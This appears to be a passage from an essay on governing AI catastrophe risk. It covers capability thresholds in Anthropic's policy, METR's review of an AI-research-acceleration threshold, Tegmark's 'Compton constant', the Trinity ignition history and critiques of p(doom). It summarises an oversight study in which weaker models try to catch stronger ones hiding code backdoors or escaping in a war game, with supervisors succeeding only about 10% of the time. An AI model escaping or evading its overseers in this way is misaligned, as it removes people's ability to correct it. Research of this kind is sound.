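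Company policies also rely on capabilities. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists abilities that call for stronger safeguards, such as significantly helping someone with an undergraduate science degree make a chemical or biological weapon. Another entry covers AI systems that could carry out sabotage leading to "substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". This refers to probability, but the policy doesn't define "substantially". OpenAI and Google DeepMind also base their policies mainly on capability levels.

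| Document | What it makes manageable | What prompts action | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Systemic risks, including loss of control | Risk tiers based on capabilities | The company, supervised by the EU's AI Office |
| California's Senate Bill 53 | Incidents, and risks above a set size of harm | An incident, or a threshold the developer has chosen | The developer, which reports to the state |
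| Anthropic's policy | Dangerous capabilities | Capability thresholds | The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy |
| International AI Safety Report | Evidence about AI risks | Nothing, since it recommends no policies | Nobody |

Companies and officials thus now manage loss of control, with specific people responsible for specific duties. They do so without a p(doom) estimate, which passes at most the first test.

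### The judgements behind a threshold

A capability threshold still depends on a judgement about probability, because someone had to decide which abilities are dangerous enough to include. In 2024 the AI governance researchers Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed making that judgement explicit. A company would first decide how much risk is acceptable and use that limit to help set its capability thresholds. It would then rely mainly on the thresholds, because abilities are easier to test than risks. Anderljung later became a vice-chair of one of the groups that drafted the EU code.

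A made-up example shows how the conversion works. Suppose a regulator will accept a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a biological catastrophe, and ten groups a year try to cause one. A new model would give each group a 1 in 50,000 chance of success:

$$10 \times \frac{1}{50{,}000} = \frac{1}{5{,}000}$$

That is twice the limit, so the threshold should be set where a model gives each group a 1 in 100,000 chance. If there are a hundred such groups, it should be set at 1 in a million. Laboratory tests can measure how much a model helps, but not how many groups will try. A company that states only the threshold leaves outsiders to guess how many groups it assumed.

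Anthropic's policy also involves a comparison between companies. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) promised safeguards that would keep risks "below acceptable levels". In February 2026 the company stopped promising to do this regardless of what its competitors did, reasoning that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% if Anthropic continues and 11% if it stops. Continuing is then safer, even though few people would call 10% acceptable. If stopping lowered the chance to 9%, stopping would be safer. The policy requires the company to explain such an argument, but not to state either probability.

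*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post about the change, predicts that some readers will be upset by the move away from "hard commitments" and points out that Anthropic could always have revised them. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* argues that it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments nobody would follow in practice. It also raises the concern that other companies would use the change as an excuse, and notes that the new safety reports still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself.

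The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve a decision to go ahead if a comparison with competitors plays a major role in it. The trust can elect most of the board, and Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trustees as "financially disinterested". This spreads authority beyond two executives, but nobody outside the company's own structure has a vote.

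### A threshold met by expectation

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had met its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress (Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). A company meets this threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation.

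Doubling means as much progress in one year as the old pace would bring in two. Anthropic gives the example of a yearly ninefold gain in effective computing power, for which double the pace would be about 81-fold. METR, which had access to the company's unredacted risk report from August, calculated that its figures implied a factor of 1.97. In the same example, that would be

$$9^{1.97} \approx 76$$

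No one can measure AI progress well enough to distinguish 76-fold from 81-fold with confidence. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

There is a good reason to let an expectation count: test results arrive after the research that produced them, so a company that waits for proof may act too late. In October Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and a week later it added that this had happened before. Responding to a false alarm would mainly take money and effort, since the company's plans at this threshold include ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of AI development and outside review.

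This forecast passes all three tests. It concerns a defined pace of progress, it is tied to a list of measures, and the company's executives are responsible for both. But outsiders can't check it. Zinner points out that the filing doesn't specify which future models it means, how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or when. Anthropic also didn't allow METR to pass on some of the company's forecasts because they might help competitors. The word "expect" is vague too, since it could describe someone who is 55% sure of a doubling or someone who is 95% sure.

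This vagueness is a problem even for much more modest forecasts. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its own safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company had "moderate confidence" of succeeding by January 2027, and that it succeeded in October. If the company had given a percentage, anyone could now score the forecast.

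### The Compton constant

The physicist Max Tegmark wants AI developers to publish their probability estimates of existential risk. In The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025), he argued that it isn't enough for companies to feel good about their systems: "They have to calculate the percentage." He expected that agreement on a number among several companies would create the "political will" for global safety rules. He had himself calculated a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat.

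Tegmark and three students at MIT had just proposed a way to estimate how often a weaker AI model would succeed in supervising a stronger one. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied games in which one model tries to get away with something and another, usually weaker, tries to stop it. They rated the models as chess players are rated and used the results to estimate the success rate when the supervised model was 400 points stronger. In chess, a player rated 400 points below an opponent is expected to score about one point in eleven.

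| Game | What the supervising model has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret killer in a party game | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping | 9.4% |

The first result is hardly better than chance, since a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time. The other three imply failure rates of 86% to 91%, close to Tegmark's 90%, although The Guardian did not explain how he reached that figure. Engels and colleagues did not claim to have measured the danger. Their models were playing roles, and a real escape might be much harder or easier. They hoped that more realistic tests would yield the "Compton constant", their name for the probability that powerful AI escapes human control.

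A rule based on the constant would also need to limit how often companies take the risk. If each new generation of AI brought a 1% chance of permanently losing control, the chance of still having control after 69 generations would be about one half:

$$0.99^{69} \approx 0.5$$

The name comes from Arthur Compton, a physicist who led part of the American atomic bomb project. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer told him of a fear that the heat of a bomb might start nuclear fusion in the air or the sea and destroy the planet. According to the writer Pearl Buck's 1959 account of their conversation, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance were more than "approximately three in one million", and the calculated chance was slightly lower.

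Later writers changed Buck's figure of three in a million. The Guardian and Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* give it as one in three million, a ninth as high. Engels and colleagues, who call the story apocryphal, give it as 3 in 100,000, ten times as high as Buck's. All of them also present it as the calculated odds, but in Buck's version it was the highest risk Compton would accept. Nautilus keeps this distinction and writes that the scientists' estimate "allegedly" met the limit.

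Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, denied that there had been any such probability. "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible," he wrote in reply to a professor who had repeated the figure in 1975. The physicists had compared the energy that fusion would release in heated air with the energy the air would lose as radiation. The losses were always larger, even on assumptions chosen to exaggerate the danger.

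Bethe's "impossible" holds only if nobody had made a mistake. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded with about two and a half times the expected force because its designers had overlooked a reaction in one of its ingredients. So a sensible person in 1945 might have put a small probability on an error in the calculation about the atmosphere. But there is no evidence that the physicists worked out that probability, which would have been a judgement about their own reliability.

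The history therefore supports only part of Tegmark's proposal. It is a good precedent for requiring a safety calculation before an irreversible step, with assumptions that other experts can challenge, but a poor one for requiring a percentage. AI researchers have no equivalent of the comparison between energy gained and lost, so a company ordered to produce a Compton constant would have to rely partly on judgement. It could also choose assumptions that put the result below the regulator's limit.

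A probability estimate also doesn't settle who may accept the risk. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) describes a taxi driver who asks a family whether to jump a rising bridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The family can refuse. Compton's limit, if he set one, applied to everyone on Earth, and the public could not refuse because the project was secret. If a government made AI companies publish their estimates, the public would know what it was being exposed to, but it would still need a procedure for refusing.

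### How an estimate becomes a duty

A number can also govern the person who believes it. The mathematician Timothy Gowers gives an example in Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* Another mathematician, Jacob Tsimerman, had received the Fields Medal that summer and announced a move into AI safety. Tsimerman then founded an institute for mathematicians who want to work on the problem, and Gowers joined its advisory panel. If mathematicians can reduce the chance of extinction by 0.1%, Gowers writes, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million:

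$$0.001 \times 8.2 \text{ billion} = 8.2 \text{ million}$$

The calculation is correct only if the 0.1% means 0.1 percentage points, such as a fall from 10% to 9.9%. If it means a 0.1% relative reduction in a 10% risk, the risk falls by 0.01 percentage points and the result is 820,000 lives.

How hard it would be to cut the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points depends on the initial risk. If it is 10%, as Hubinger's estimate suggests, mathematicians would have to remove a hundredth of it. If it is 0.38%, the superforecasters' figure for 2100, they would have to remove about a quarter. If it is below 0.1%, a cut that large is impossible.

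If the estimate is 100 times too high, the expected number of lives saved falls to 82,000. If the institute's work cost $100 million, the original estimate would imply about $12 per life and the corrected one about $1,200. Effective malaria charities spend roughly $5,000 per life saved, so the institute's work would still look less expensive. A second error of the same size would raise its cost to about $120,000 per life and make the charities the better choice.

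This makes the argument resilient, but also suspicious. When the stakes are billions of lives, almost any probability that people can imagine produces a duty to act, so the conclusion hardly depends on evidence about the probability. The direction of the effect matters more. Suppose there is a 51% chance that the research reduces the danger by 0.1 percentage points, and a 49% chance that it increases the danger by the same amount, for instance by helping companies build stronger AI sooner. The expected benefit is then

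$$(0.51 - 0.49) \times 0.001 \times 8.2 \text{ billion} = 164{,}000 \text{ lives}$$

If the two chances are swapped, the research results in the loss of 164,000 lives. A forecaster's error of two percentage points about whether the research helps can therefore turn a duty to do it into a duty to stop it.

Gowers does not think the sum settles the matter. He joined the panel because he did not know how worried he ought to be, and he wants more people to think seriously about the question. But he says he had avoided the subject because he feared what he would have to do about it. He asks whether, if he came to believe there was a 30% chance that AI would kill everyone within five years, he could look his young grandson in the face without making a big effort to prevent it. This counts as government in Foucault's sense because someone who believes the number sees a danger, a career or cause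 to take up, and a responsibility to act, with no official involved.

### Foucauldian and related readings of AI risk

Some scholars have applied such ideas to AI, though mostly not to p(doom). *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) comes closest. It uses the concept of "sociotechnical imaginaries", shared pictures of the future that influence what institutions fund and regulate. It argues that people who fear extinction push for technical alignment research and global containment, while critics who consider present harms more urgent point to inequality and power. Both pictures guide policy before anyone has established which is right. The paper recommends a more pragmatic approach that treats neither future as inevitable.

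*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) uses governmentality to describe the power of AI itself, and argues that this power could sideline the state and its laws somewhat as earlier techniques of government did. *AI Literacy* (2026) takes up Foucault's concept of "power-knowledge", the idea that new fields of knowledge, such as psychiatry, arose together with new forms of power. It argues that every system of knowledge must select what it includes, and that this selection is always a form of power.

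None of these three works analyses p(doom), and Aradau and van Munster, whose account of governing catastrophe fits it best, wrote about terrorism. A Foucauldian could begin by noting that a single percentage for humanity presents everyone as facing the same danger, which draws attention away from who profits from AI and who is already losing by it. The percentage also favours people who are comfortable with probabilities, many of whom work for AI companies or for organisations that study them. It presents the development of AI as something that will happen to people with some probability, although companies and governments are choosing to do it.

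This account reasonably explains how the number directs attention, but it overstates the number's role in governance. Under the EU code, California's law and Anthropic's policy, authority belongs to companies and officials who use capability thresholds. A Foucauldian who wants to know who governs AI would learn more by studying how those thresholds are chosen.

### Whether serving power makes a number unfounded

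Critics often argue that a number which serves someone's interests can't be trusted. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, observes that Anthropic opposed one Californian safety bill and endorsed a far weaker one while presenting itself as a leader on safety. If warnings help a company influence its own regulation, perhaps it issues them only for that purpose.

The best argument for this suspicion concerns evidence. Suppose an official gives a 20% chance that the danger from AI is high, and then a company warns that it is. If the company would have issued the warning with the same probability either way, because warnings are good for business, the official has learned nothing and should stay at 20%. If it would have issued the warning with an 80% probability when the danger was high and a 20% probability when it was low, the official should move to

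$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.2} = 50\%$$

A speaker's interests affect how strong their statement is as evidence. These interests matter most for claims about extinction, where most listeners have little other evidence.

But this argument can only remove support for a number. In the first case, the official's estimate stays at 20% rather than falling to zero. The argument also applies to reassuring numbers. A company that wants to sell AI, avoid regulation or attract investors has reasons to call the danger negligible, and a researcher whose career depends on AI may prefer to believe it. Someone who discards every estimate from an interested party has no estimate left, and so can't conclude that the danger is small.

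The best counterargument is that many numbers that serve those in power are also accurate. Life tables helped states and insurers manage whole populations, and they are among the most reliable statistics. Foucault's idea of power-knowledge doesn't imply that knowledge is false. If all knowledge is bound up with power, as *AI Literacy* argues, then a connection with power can't distinguish unfounded numbers from well-founded ones.

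The history of life tables shows how checking an estimate against outcomes can reveal its error. In the late eighteenth century, British insurers adopted a table from Northampton that made people appear to die younger than they did, which let the insurers charge too much for life insurance. From 1808 the government used the same table to sell annuities, which pay a yearly income until the buyer dies, and lost money because buyers lived longer than the table implied. A critic who noticed the insurers' profits would have been right to be suspicious, but would not have known how wrong the table was. John Finlaison, who became the government's actuary, measured the error by counting deaths among annuity buyers.

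Interests are therefore a reason to look for an independent check, and the number should be judged by the result of that check. METR compared the public version of Anthropic's August report with the unredacted one and concluded that the public version understated how much AI development had accelerated. It could do this because there were measurements to compare. An outsider with complete access to Hubinger's notes could find out how he arrived at 10% and whether the steps were consistent, but would have no count of deaths to compare the estimate with.
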